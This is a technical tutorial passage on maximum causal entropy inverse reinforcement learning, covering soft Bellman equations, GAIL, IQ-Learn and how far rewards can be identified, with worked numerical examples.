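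Their experiment on FrozenLake, a standard test environment with 16 states and random transitions, supports the same conclusion. They measured how much value, summed over all states, an agent would lose by planning with the learned reward. With 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy, the loss was about 55 for the exact algorithm, against 634 and 597 for the 2008 and 2010 versions. More demonstrations did not bring the exact algorithm's loss to zero, because even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. The loss disappeared when they removed the failed episodes from the data. A method that could distinguish chance failures from poor choices would not have needed this step. In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* proposed a form of entropy in which later chance events cannot influence earlier choices.

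## Causal entropy for environments with chance outcomes (2010)

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky action that is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or −2. The risky action's average reward is 0, so an agent that cares about average reward should choose it less than half the time. However, the 2008 path model gives the risky action a probability of about 0.58.

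The error arises because the path model exponentiates the reward of each outcome before averaging. The risky action gets a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2, about 3.76, nearly all of it from the win, while the safe action gets e, about 2.72. The model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010 averages the payoffs before exponentiating, which gives the risky action a weight of e⁰ = 1 and a probability of 1/(1 + e), about 0.27.

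They point out that the older model in effect lets the agent choose the next state itself and adds ln P(s′|s, a) to its reward. In the example, choosing the win would reduce the agent's reward by ln 2, about 0.69, leaving 1.31, which is better than a sure 1. No real agent can choose the win, because no policy can change how often a coin lands heads.

The path model gives an observer the wrong reward as well as the wrong forecast. If a demonstrator takes the risky action 27% of the time, and so earns 0.73 on average, the causal model recovers the weight on money, θ = 1. The path model matches the same average at θ ≈ 0.11, partly because it gives bets a 61% chance of winning. An apprentice that follows the path model's action probabilities takes the risky action 48% of the time and earns 0.52 on average with a real coin, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee fails.

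The 2008 algorithm does even worse here. It combines the path model's action probabilities with the coin's true odds, and no value of θ brings the probability of the risky action below 47%. The gradient stays positive for every θ, so the weight grows without limit and the apprentice ends up always taking the risky action.

### Causal entropy

The 2010 paper changes the quantity that the observer maximises. It starts from the causally conditioned probability of a sequence of actions,

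P(actions ‖ states) = Π P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Each action depends only on states and actions up to that moment. In an ordinary conditional probability, each action would depend on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. The double-bar notation comes from work on communication channels with feedback, where the sender also cannot know the future.

Causal entropy is the expected value of −ln P(actions ‖ states). In an MDP the current state is all that the agent needs to know, so the causal entropy is

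H = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The 2010 definition has no discount factor. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add one to discount the entropy of later choices at the same rate as later rewards.

The bet shows how causal entropy differs from related entropy measures. Let b be the probability of the risky action and h(b) the entropy of that one choice.

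| Kind of entropy | In the bet | Value at b = 1/2 | Largest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | h(b) | 0.69 | b = 1/2 |
| Whole path | h(b) + b ln 2 | 1.04 | b = 2/3 |
| Actions given all states | 0 | 0 | any b |

The last row is zero because the payoff reveals which action the agent took. The extra term in the middle row is the randomness of the coin. Gleave and Toyer show that path entropy is always the sum of causal entropy and the entropy of the transitions, and that maximising it creates a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. In the bet, this bias is equivalent to a bonus of ln 2 for gambling. An agent that maximised its pay plus path entropy would take the risky action 42% of the time, even if it knew the coin's odds.

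Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had come close to this solution in 2009. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, they called their 2008 treatment of chance approximate and proposed an exact one, which maximises the entropy of paths relative to the distribution that the environment's transitions produce by themselves. Snoswell and colleagues later solved this problem as stated, and the solution is the 2008 formula again. But the recursion in the 2009 paper averages over next states inside the exponential, as the causal model does, although it seems to be missing a logarithm. The stated problem leads to the causal model only if the path distribution must also keep the true transition probabilities. With that constraint, the transition terms cancel, and for paths of fixed length the relative entropy equals the causal entropy up to a constant.

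### The soft Bellman equations

The observer now looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, with the transition probabilities held fixed. As in 2008, a multiplier on each feature constraint turns into a reward weight. For given weights, the remaining problem is to choose a policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ],

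where r(s, a) is the weighted sum of features and τ is the temperature, the weight on entropy. The derivation from feature matching has τ = 1.

This problem can be solved backwards in time. Let V(s′) be the best total, reward and weighted entropy together, that the agent can attain from the next state s′. Taking action a in state s is then worth

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

In state s, the agent picks probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σ π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − τ ln π(a|s)). With a multiplier κ to keep the probabilities summing to one, the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) must vanish:

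Q(s, a) − τ ln π(a|s) − τ + κ = 0.

Hence π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Putting this back into the sum gives the value of the state:

V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations, V is the soft value function, and π is the soft-optimal policy. Chance appears only in the equation for Q, as a plain average, which is why the risky action gets 0.27. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum that exceeds the true maximum by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Replacing it with the true maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equation. With a finite horizon, the observer computes V backwards from the last step. With an infinite horizon and γ below one, repeating the update from any starting point converges to the only solution.

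Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability and doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. They also note that a higher temperature makes the action probabilities more even, and that the policy approaches an ordinary optimal one as the temperature goes to zero.

The running example satisfies these equations at temperature 1, with soft values V(L) = 2 ln 4 and V(R) = 2 ln 12. Multiplying these by the discount factor of 1/2 gives ln 4 and ln 12 for the next state, and being in R adds a reward of ln 9.

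| State | Action | Q | exp(Q) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | ln 4 | 4 | 1/4 |
| L | move | ln 12 | 12 | 3/4 |
| R | stay | ln 9 + ln 12 | 108 | 3/4 |
| R | move | ln 9 + ln 4 | 36 | 1/4 |

The exponentials sum to 16 in L and 144 in R. Since ln 16 = 2 ln 4 and ln 144 = 2 ln 12, the values are consistent. The demonstrator's policy is exactly soft-optimal for its true reward.

Discounting the entropy along with the reward removes the error that produced the path model's weight of 3.59 on R. Without discounting, the path and causal models are identical whenever actions have deterministic outcomes. The causal model therefore also gives extra probability to parts of a map with many near-duplicate routes.

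Behaviour determines the reward only relative to the temperature, τ. In the example, the odds of heading for R are 3 to the power 1/τ, so raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability from 75% to 63%, and doubling the reward brings it back to 75%. Setting the temperature to 1 is a convention, much like the assumed reliability in Ramachandran and Amir's model. But their action values are calculated as if the agent will behave optimally after its next choice, whereas soft values are calculated as if it will keep choosing at random, and include a bonus for that future randomness. The bonus is odd if the randomness represents mistakes, which is how Gleave and Toyer suggest interpreting it.

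### Fitting the weights

The observer fits the weights with the same two passes as in 2008, except that the backward pass now computes the soft-optimal policy. The forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, so the model cannot match the features by treating lucky outcomes as more likely than they are.

Lucky outcomes in the data can still cause problems. If an observer sees three risky bets and all three happen to win, the average payoff is 2, which no policy can achieve in expectation. The proof in the 2010 paper requires that some policy can meet the constraints. Ziebart and colleagues note that this holds if the observer computes the demonstrator's feature expectations from its choices and the known odds. The average payoff for the three bets is then zero. With the same calculation, Snoswell and colleagues would not have needed to remove the failed FrozenLake episodes.

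The proof also assumes that the fitted policy gives every action a nonzero probability. If the demonstrator never errs, the remedy is again to relax the constraints slightly.

If the problem is convex, a search cannot get stuck at a false optimum. Whether it is convex depends on the choice of variables. Gleave and Toyer say that it is not convex in general when the variables are the action probabilities at each step, because the feature totals then involve products of those probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues make it convex by using the causally conditioned probabilities of whole sequences instead. Occupancy measures also make it convex, with far fewer variables, and later work builds on them.

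### The best forecast in the worst case

Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), shows that among all forecasts of the demonstrator's actions, the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss. This is a firmer justification for maximum entropy than a preference for modest assumptions.

Log loss is −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to the action the demonstrator then took. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1 and 0.69 if it was 1/2. In a hypothetical game, the observer announces a forecast for every state, and an adversary then chooses the demonstrator's policy to make the loss as high as possible. The adversary may choose any policy with the observed feature expectations. The 2010 paper obtains the result by extending a theorem of Grünwald and Dawid to games in which information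 arrives step by step.

For a soft-optimal forecast at temperature 1, the proof is short. The loss on one action is

−ln π(a|s) = V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

In the expected discounted sum over time, all values after the first cancel, so the total expected loss is V(s₀) minus the demonstrator's expected reward. Every policy available to the adversary has the same feature expectations, and therefore the same expected reward under the fitted weights, so the adversary's choice doesn't affect the loss. Any other forecast does worse when the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy, because only the true probabilities minimise expected log loss.

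In the running example, suppose the observer knows only the demonstrator's discounted time in R. The table compares two forecasts that match this time, one of them the soft-optimal forecast, against three demonstrators that also match it. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of heading for R, first from L and then from R.

| Forecast | Demonstrator (1, 1/3) | Demonstrator (3/4, 3/4) | Demonstrator (3/5, 1) |
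|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal (3/4, 3/4) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Alternative (9/10, 1/2) | 0.65 | 1.34 | 1.75 |

The alternative is much better against the first demonstrator and much worse against the last, so an observer with some reason to expect the first should use the alternative. The theorem supports using the soft-optimal forecast when the observer knows only the feature expectations and the environment, and wants to guard against the worst case.

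The result supports using the method to predict behaviour, even if the demonstrator does not maximise anything. Like the feature-matching guarantee, it is therefore not evidence that the weights are the demonstrator's preferences.

### Simulated pilots, pursuers and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model in three simulated settings. The most relevant to chance outcomes is a pursuit game with three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeed with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent gains or loses when it shares a square with either of the others. In six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted actions better than a model that, like the 2008 one, averages over future states after exponentiating.

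The agents in this game picked a planning horizon at random at each step and acted optimally for it, rather than following soft-optimal policies. The causal model therefore misdescribed their errors, yet it still did better. But its fitting procedure for several agents adjusts one agent at a time and may miss the best solution, so the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

In a helicopter simulator, the group generated five demonstration flights by adding noise to a controller that tries to hover. Maximum-margin planning learned a cost function whose optimal controller flew badly, since no cost function makes noisy flying optimal. Measured by the original cost function, the controller learned with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

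In the third setting, a mechanic tests and repairs a car without directly seeing what is broken. The observer conditions each action on the test results so far, which are all the mechanic could know. The features are the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken, so the weights could in principle be used to distinguish an honest mechanic from a greedy one. The model predicted actions better than a count of past frequencies did, even with a tenth of the data. But the simulated mechanic chose the action with the highest value after random noise was added, which is close to what the model assumes. The baseline also did not model goals. None of the three experiments used human choices under uncertainty.

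### Does the path model assume a myopic demonstrator?

Cao and colleagues criticise the path formulation on other grounds. Under that formulation, a path's probability is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. They compare this distribution with the paths of a soft-optimal agent and conclude that the formulation implicitly assumes π(a|s) is proportional to exp(r(s, a)). An agent with that policy considers only its immediate reward, so many IRL methods would tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator.

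A simple example shows that the 2008 path model takes later rewards into account. An agent chooses between two corridors. Neither gives any reward for ten steps, and then the first gives a reward of ln 3 and the second gives none. A myopic agent would choose each corridor half the time. The 2008 backward recursion starts with weights of 3 and 1 at the ends of the corridors and carries them back to the fork, so the path model gives the first corridor a probability of 3/4. The soft-optimal policy without discounting gives the same probability. The 2009 paper states that an action's probability depends on the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that begin with it.

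The remark wrongly treats each factor exp(r(s, a)) in a path's probability as an action probability. These factors need not sum to one over the actions in a state. The backward pass turns them into action probabilities by accounting for future rewards.

The two readings agree when the factors sum to one, which happens if the reward is r(s, a) = ln π(a|s). Every backward weight then equals one, so the future no longer affects the choice of action. Cao and colleagues prove that this reward is always among those that generate a given soft-optimal policy at temperature 1. In the running example, the reward is ln(3/4) for heading towards R, ln(1/4) for heading towards L, and zero for being in either state. An observer who allows a separate reward for every state and action can therefore always describe the demonstrator as myopic, but the path model does not require this description.

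## Reward recovery as the dual of matching occupancy measures (from 2016)

In the original MaxEnt IRL, rewards were built from hand-chosen features. In 2016, Ho and Ermon let every state-action pair have its own reward, and proved that an apprentice trained on the inferred reward has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. In their proof, the reward is a dual variable, a set of multipliers on the constraint that the two occupancy measures match. Ho and Ermon were interested in imitation, and concluded that an apprentice could learn without computing the reward. An observer who wants the reward can use the same mathematics to find it.

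### Causal entropy as a concave function

Dividing d(s, a) by its state total gives the policy, so causal entropy depends only on the occupancy measure:

H̄(d) = −Σ d(s, a) ln( d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′) ),

where the inner sum runs over the actions a′. Because d sums to one, H̄ is the discounted total from the previous section multiplied by 1 − γ. The demonstrator in the running example always chooses with odds of three to one, so its H̄ is 0.56.

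Ho and Ermon prove that H̄ is strictly concave, so a blend of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than the average of their entropies. For example, an agent that stays in L forever has no entropy, and neither does one that moves to R and stays there. An equal blend of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a memoryless agent that leaves L one time in three and then stays in R, and its H̄ is 0.48.

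Expected reward is linear in d, so expected reward plus weighted entropy is also strictly concave. Every reward function therefore has exactly one soft-optimal occupancy measure.

### The max-min problem

Let d* be the demonstrator's occupancy measure and d the apprentice's. The observer looks for the reward r that maximises

min over d of [ Σ (d*(s, a) − d(s, a)) r(s, a) − τ H̄(d) ] − ψ(r).

Ho and Ermon write this with costs, which are negative rewards. The inner minimum corresponds to training the apprentice to collect as much reward and weighted entropy as it can. The outer maximum finds a reward on which the demonstrator does well compared with that apprentice. The last term, ψ, is a convex regulariser that penalises some reward functions.

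The table shows the problem for the running example, with temperature 1, no regulariser, and a reward of x for being in R.

| x | Demonstrator's reward | Apprentice's reward plus entropy | Difference | Apprentice's time in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.250 |
| ln 9 (true) | 0.82 | 1.39 | −0.56 | 0.375 |
| ln 81 | 1.65 | 2.30 | −0.65 | 0.450 |

The difference is largest at the true reward, where the apprentice spends as much time in R as the demonstrator does. In general, the derivative of the objective with respect to r(s, a) is d*(s, a) − d(s, a), so gradient ascent raises the reward of any state-action pair that the apprentice visits less often than the demonstrator does.

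### Why the apprentice matches the demonstrator

Suppose that ψ is constant, so the observer has no preference among rewards. The proof begins with a problem that looks too easy to be useful: maximise τ H̄(d) over all valid occupancy measures, subject to d(s, a) = d*(s, a) for every pair. Only d* satisfies the constraints. But attaching a multiplier r(s, a) to each of them gives the Lagrangian

τ H̄(d) + Σ r(s, a) (d(s, a) − d*(s, a)),

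which is the expression in the max-min problem with its sign reversed. The search for a reward is therefore the dual of the matching problem, and the rewards are its multipliers.

For any reward, the apprentice could copy the demonstrator, which would cancel the reward terms and leave −τ H̄(d*). The apprentice's best choice makes the expression at least that low, so no reward can give the observer more than −τ H̄(d*), which is −0.56 in the example.

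A reward reaches this limit only if copying the demonstrator is optimal for the apprentice. Strict concavity makes the optimum unique, so an apprentice trained on such a reward must have the occupancy measure d*, and its policy agrees with the demonstrator's in every state the demonstrator visits.

A finite reward reaches the limit whenever the demonstrator gives every action some probability, as the formula below shows. If the demonstrator never takes one of the actions available in a state it visits, no finite reward reaches the limit, just as no finite weight fitted perfectly consistent behaviour in the 2008 method. Ho and Ermon's theorem does not cover this case.

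The duality also explains why earlier algorithms were slow. At each step, they solved a complete reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward, then changed the reward slightly and started again.

As with feature matching, the existence of a matching reward is not evidence that the demonstrator has preferences, because a matching reward would exist even for an agent that chose its actions by rolling dice.

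### Reading the reward off the occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon did not write out the reward, but a second set of multipliers gives it directly. For a fixed reward, the soft-optimal occupancy measure maximises Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) + τ H̄(d) subject to the flow constraints. Give the constraint for each state a multiplier v(s), and differentiate the Lagrangian with respect to a single entry d(s, a):

- The reward term contributes r(s, a).
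- The entropy term contributes −τ ln π(a|s), because its other parts cancel.
- The flow constraint for s contributes −v(s), and the constraints for the states that may follow contribute γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

At the maximum these contributions sum to zero, so

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The reward is the temperature times the log of the policy, plus a multiplier v for the current state, minus the discounted expected value of v at the next state. Comparing this with the soft Bellman equations shows that v is the soft value function.

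The observer can compute the first term from the occupancy measure, but not the multipliers, because any choice of v gives a reward for which the demonstrator is soft-optimal. Fixing the multipliers requires a further assumption.

In the running example, the observer might assume that being in L is worth nothing, whichever action the agent takes. The formula then gives two equations:

ln(1/4) + v(L) − v(L)/2 = 0,

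ln(3/4) + v(L) − v(R)/2 = 0.

Their solution is v(L) = 2 ln 4 and v(R) = 2 ln 12, and the formula now gives the rewards in R as well.

| State | Action | Occupancy | Policy | Reward if v = 0 | Reward if L is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 5/32 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 0 |
| L | move | 15/32 | 3/4 | −0.29 | 0 |
| R | stay | 9/32 | 3/4 | −0.29 | 2.20 |
| R | move | 3/32 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 2.20 |

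The last column is the true reward, with ln 9 for both actions in R. The column before it uses the same four occupancy numbers and explains the behaviour equally well. The observer recovered the true reward because the assumption about L happened to be correct.

Researchers have also extended MaxEnt IRL to mean-field games, which model very large populations where each agent's environment depends on the others' average behaviour. If the population is in equilibrium, the observer can hold its average behaviour fixed, and a single agent again faces an ordinary MDP with flow constraints.

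### Too few demonstrations

The theorem assumes that the observer knows d* exactly. With a finite sample in a large environment, most of the estimated occupancies are zero only because the demonstrator did not happen to visit those state-action pairs. An apprentice that matched the estimates exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs.

This can happen even with two states. The demonstrator chooses "move" in R one time in four, so if the observer records five choices there, there is a 24% chance that none of them is "move". In that case, the estimated probability of leaving R is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the formula assigns "move" an infinitely bad reward.

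Recorded frequencies can also violate the flow constraints, for instance when a recording stops early, and then no policy matches them. Some reward is higher on average under the recorded frequencies than under any that an apprentice could achieve, and scaling that reward up improves the objective without limit.

Exact matching is also impractical to compute because it needs one constraint for every state-action pair. For these reasons, Ho and Ermon relaxed it by choosing a non-constant ψ.

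### Regularisers as distances

For a convex regulariser, the order of the maximum and minimum in the observer's problem doesn't matter. Taking the maximum over rewards first leaves the apprentice with the task of minimising

ψ*(d* − d) − τ H̄(d), where ψ*(x) = max over r of [ Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) − ψ(r) ].

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Here it measures how far the apprentice's occupancy measure is from the demonstrator's, so each way of penalising rewards corresponds to a way of measuring imitation error. Ho and Ermon derived this result and showed that it includes the older feature-matching methods. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues worked out the last three rows of the table in *IQ-Learn* (2021).

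| Restriction or penalty on the reward | What the apprentice minimises, apart from entropy |
|---|---|
| None | Zero if the occupancy measures are equal, infinity otherwise |
| Weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Distance between feature expectations |
| Values between −R and R | 2R times the total variation distance |
| Smoothness, with slope at most K | K times the Wasserstein distance |
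| αr², averaged over the demonstrator's pairs | χ² divergence divided by 4α |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The χ² divergence sums the squared differences, each divided by the corresponding probability under one of the distributions.

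A regulariser makes the problem manageable, but it also changes the reward. With the squared penalty, the best reward against a given apprentice is (1 − d(s, a)/d*(s, a))/(2α), which is zero wherever the apprentice matches the demonstrator. But a reward of zero everywhere would make the apprentice choose at random, so the solution is a compromise between matching the demonstrator and maximising entropy.

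Suppose a demonstrator makes a single choice between two actions, favoring one by three to one. Without a penalty, the inferred rewards differ by ln 3, about 1.10. With α = 1/2 and temperature 1, they differ by only 0.58, and the apprentice picks the better action 64% of the time instead of 75%. A lighter penalty would reduce both errors but would protect less against gaps in the data.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

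Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that would permit any pattern of rewards and still work in large environments. Theirs requires rewards to be positive and charges a penalty of r − ln(1 − e^(−r)), averaged over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. Writing D for e^(−r) turns the maximum over rewards into the maximum of

Σ d(s, a) ln D(s, a) + Σ d*(s, a) ln(1 − D(s, a)).

This is the usual score for a classifier that sees a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the apprentice rather than the demonstrator. Up to a constant, the best achievable score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal.

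The same score appears in generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces artificial images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) applies the idea to behaviour. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The apprentice acts in the environment and records its state-action pairs.
2. The classifier adjusts its weights to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's.
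3. The apprentice improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with −ln D as the reward. The update limits how far the policy can move, because estimates from a finite sample are noisy.

The algorithm updates the apprentice's policy only slightly before updating the classifier again, so it never has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward. It also doesn't need a model of the transition probabilities.

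Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and six used a physics simulator, including a humanoid with 376 observed variables. They trained demonstrators on each task's true reward and recorded sets of trajectories, with about 50 state-action pairs in each trajectory. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and with two feature-based apprenticeship methods, one that matches average features and one that guards against the worst single feature. All methods used the same neural network architecture for their policies, and GAIL and the two feature-based methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment.

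The table gives average scores with the smallest set of demonstrations for five of the tasks.

| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | Average features | Worst feature | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
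| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL was the best or nearly the best method on all five. On Ant, both feature-based methods did much worse than acting at random, which scored −70. That fits the theory, since the linear rewards they use may be unable to describe what the demonstrator was doing.

The results were less one-sided elsewhere. On Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67 when each was given four trajectories. GAIL's score was worse than the random policy's −43. In Ho and Ermon's detailed results for the classic tasks, matching average features scored slightly higher than GAIL in four comparisons, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods on these tasks. Those four differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

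GAIL used demonstrations efficiently but needed a great deal of interaction with the environment. The policy trained on the Humanoid task generated 75 million state-action pairs during training, and Ho and Ermon say that GAIL generally needed about as much interaction as it took to train the expert policies from the true reward.

These experiments measured imitation and did not test whether the inferred rewards were right, which there is good reason to doubt. The best classifier is D = d/(d + d*), so once the apprentice matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 and the reward is ln 2 for every state-action pair. On every task except Reacher, Ho and Ermon set the weight on entropy to zero, which makes exact matching the goal. Perfect training on those tasks would thus have ended with a constant reward, the degenerate answer that Ng and Russell had tried to avoid in 2000. GAIL's reward is useful for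 correcting an apprentice that still makes mistakes, but it does not describe what the demonstrator wants.

### Inverse soft-Q learning

Adversarial training is often unstable because the classifier and the apprentice keep changing in response to each other. Garg and his co-authors avoided adversarial training with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), which learns soft action values, Q(s, a), in place of a reward and a policy.

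At temperature 1, a table of action values determines everything else. The soft Bellman equations turn it into state values V(s) and a soft-optimal policy, and rearranging them gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

The apprentice's best response is now available as a formula, so the inner minimum disappears. What remains is to choose Q to maximise

Σ d*(s, a) r(s, a) − (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) − ψ(r).

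The first term is the demonstrator's reward, and the second is the highest total of reward and entropy that any apprentice could obtain. Garg and colleagues proved that the objective is concave in Q, so in a finite environment every local maximum is also a global one. When actions are continuous, V is hard to compute, so the method trains a separate policy to approximate the best response.

IQ-Learn imitated well from very little data. With one demonstration on Humanoid, it scored 5,227, against 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the demonstrator. Its lead over GAIL was much smaller on Hopper, where it scored 3,546 and GAIL scored 3,253.

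The method also returns a reward, and on Hopper this reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. Garg and colleagues cite the correlation as justification for using IQ-Learn to infer rewards. However, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a derivation that makes the claim hard to generalise. By the flow constraints, the first two terms of the objective are together equal to

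Σ d*(s, a) (Q(s, a) − V(s)) = Σ d*(s, a) ln π(a|s).

This is the average log probability of the demonstrator's actions, which behavioural cloning maximises. Adding any function of the state to Q changes the reward but not this average. Only the regulariser selects one reward from the many that fit, and Kang describes its choice as a penalty preference rather than statistical identification of the true reward.

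In the running example, that preference can select a reward far from the true one. If the observer knows the occupancy measure exactly and uses a squared penalty light enough for the policy to match it perfectly, the penalty selects the matching reward with the smallest average square.

| State | Action | True reward | Reward selected by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0 | −0.82 |
| L | move | 0 | 0.09 |
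| R | stay | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| R | move | 2.20 | −0.46 |

Both rewards make the demonstrator exactly soft-optimal, but their occupancy-weighted correlation is only 0.41, and the selected reward penalises an action in R that is really worth 2.20. The correlation on Hopper therefore doesn't show that good imitation produces accurate rewards in general. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and do not transfer easily to a new environment.

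The IQ-Learn implementation for continuous tasks also differed from the theory. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out in *LS-IQ* that penalising rewards only on the demonstrator's pairs made training unstable on these tasks, so the implementation penalised them on the apprentice's pairs too. This makes the regulariser depend on the policy, so the formula for the apprentice's best response no longer holds exactly. Al-Hafez and colleagues derived a corrected update.

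They also found that, for a given apprentice, the best reward under the mixed penalty is (d* − d)/(d* + d) for each pair, divided by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. The reward now stays within fixed bounds, which helps explain why the change stabilised training, but it is again zero wherever the two agents behave alike.

### Bellman errors that cancel

Economists have long studied the same inference problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their models, the agent always takes the best action, but the reward for each action includes a random shock that only the agent sees. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is the standard example.

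If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the agent's choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal policy. Kang's lecture note proves that, with shocks of unit scale and mean zero, the two models imply the same distribution over observed paths. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent randomises or responds to circumstances the observer doesn't see. The economists' account also explains the bonus for future randomness in soft values, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one with a favourable shock.

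Economists usually want the reward itself, to predict how people would respond to a new policy or price. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) had this aim when they criticised occupancy matching in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. "Offline" means the observer has only a fixed set of records and cannot experiment in the environment.

The apprentice's values satisfy a Bellman equation for its own policy. Substituting the demonstrator's policy into that equation may produce a Bellman error at each state-action pair. Kang and colleagues proved that when both agents begin with the same state and action, the difference between their expected rewards equals the average of these errors over the demonstrator's occupancy measure. If their expected rewards are equal, the errors therefore average to zero, though individual pairs may still have positive or negative errors.

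The same cancellation occurs with state values in the running example. Suppose an apprentice always moves from L to R and then stays in R one time in three. It spends as much discounted time in R as the demonstrator and earns the same reward. The table compares its state values, excluding entropy, with what an agent would get by following the demonstrator's policy for one step and the apprentice's afterwards.

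| State | Apprentice's value | Value after one step of the demonstrator's policy | Error | Demonstrator's time in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.65 | 1.44 | −0.21 | 5/8 |
| R | 3.30 | 3.64 | +0.34 | 3/8 |

The errors are far from zero, but their weighted average is exactly zero.

Kang and colleagues conclude that occupancy matching, even without a regulariser, need not satisfy the Bellman equation at every pair, and that computing a reward from the resulting action values is therefore invalid. This seems too strong for exact matching. If the two occupancy measures agree at every pair, the two policies agree in every state that the demonstrator visits, and all the errors in those states are zero. The apprentice in the table matches only the total time in each state, not the occupancy of each pair.

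The criticism does apply to matching in practice in large environments, with limited features, a finite sample or an imperfectly fitted neural network. The resulting errors can seriously distort a reward computed afterwards. Suppose an observer settles on a policy that moves from L to R nine times in ten and, once in R, stays there half the time. This policy also matches the demonstrator's total time in R. If the observer correctly assumes that L is worth nothing, the reward computed from this policy is 3.81 for staying in R and 6.00 for leaving it. The true reward is 2.20 for both, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator especially liked leaving.

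IQ-Learn is a special case because it defines its reward by the soft Bellman equation. Kang observes in a lecture note that Q then satisfies that equation by construction, however poorly it fits the demonstrator. A check of the equation would always pass, so the observer would have to compare the fitted policy with the demonstrator's choices state by state to find the mistake.

Kang and colleagues propose fitting action values that make the observed choices probable and also satisfy the soft Bellman equation for one action in each state, where the observer already knows that action's reward. The method does not need to estimate the transition probabilities. With unlimited data, these two conditions together determine the reward of every action in every state that the demonstrator visits. The result requires the known rewards, which have to come from outside the data because the demonstrator's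 choices are compatible with any values the observer assigns to those rewards.

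## Which rewards fit the same occupancy measure (from 2021)

A demonstrator's choices leave part of its reward undetermined, however long an observer watches. In 2021 Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much is undetermined when the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, with the transition probabilities, the temperature τ and a discount factor γ below one held fixed. For every function v of the state, there is exactly one reward for which π is soft-optimal and v is the soft value function. This reward is given by the previous section's formula, τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

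To see that this reward works, suppose that reaching a state s′ is worth v(s′). The next-state terms then cancel, and the action value is

Q(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s).

The soft Bellman equation turns these action values into a state value:

τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) = v(s) + τ ln Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the action probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation, and the policy that goes with it is π.

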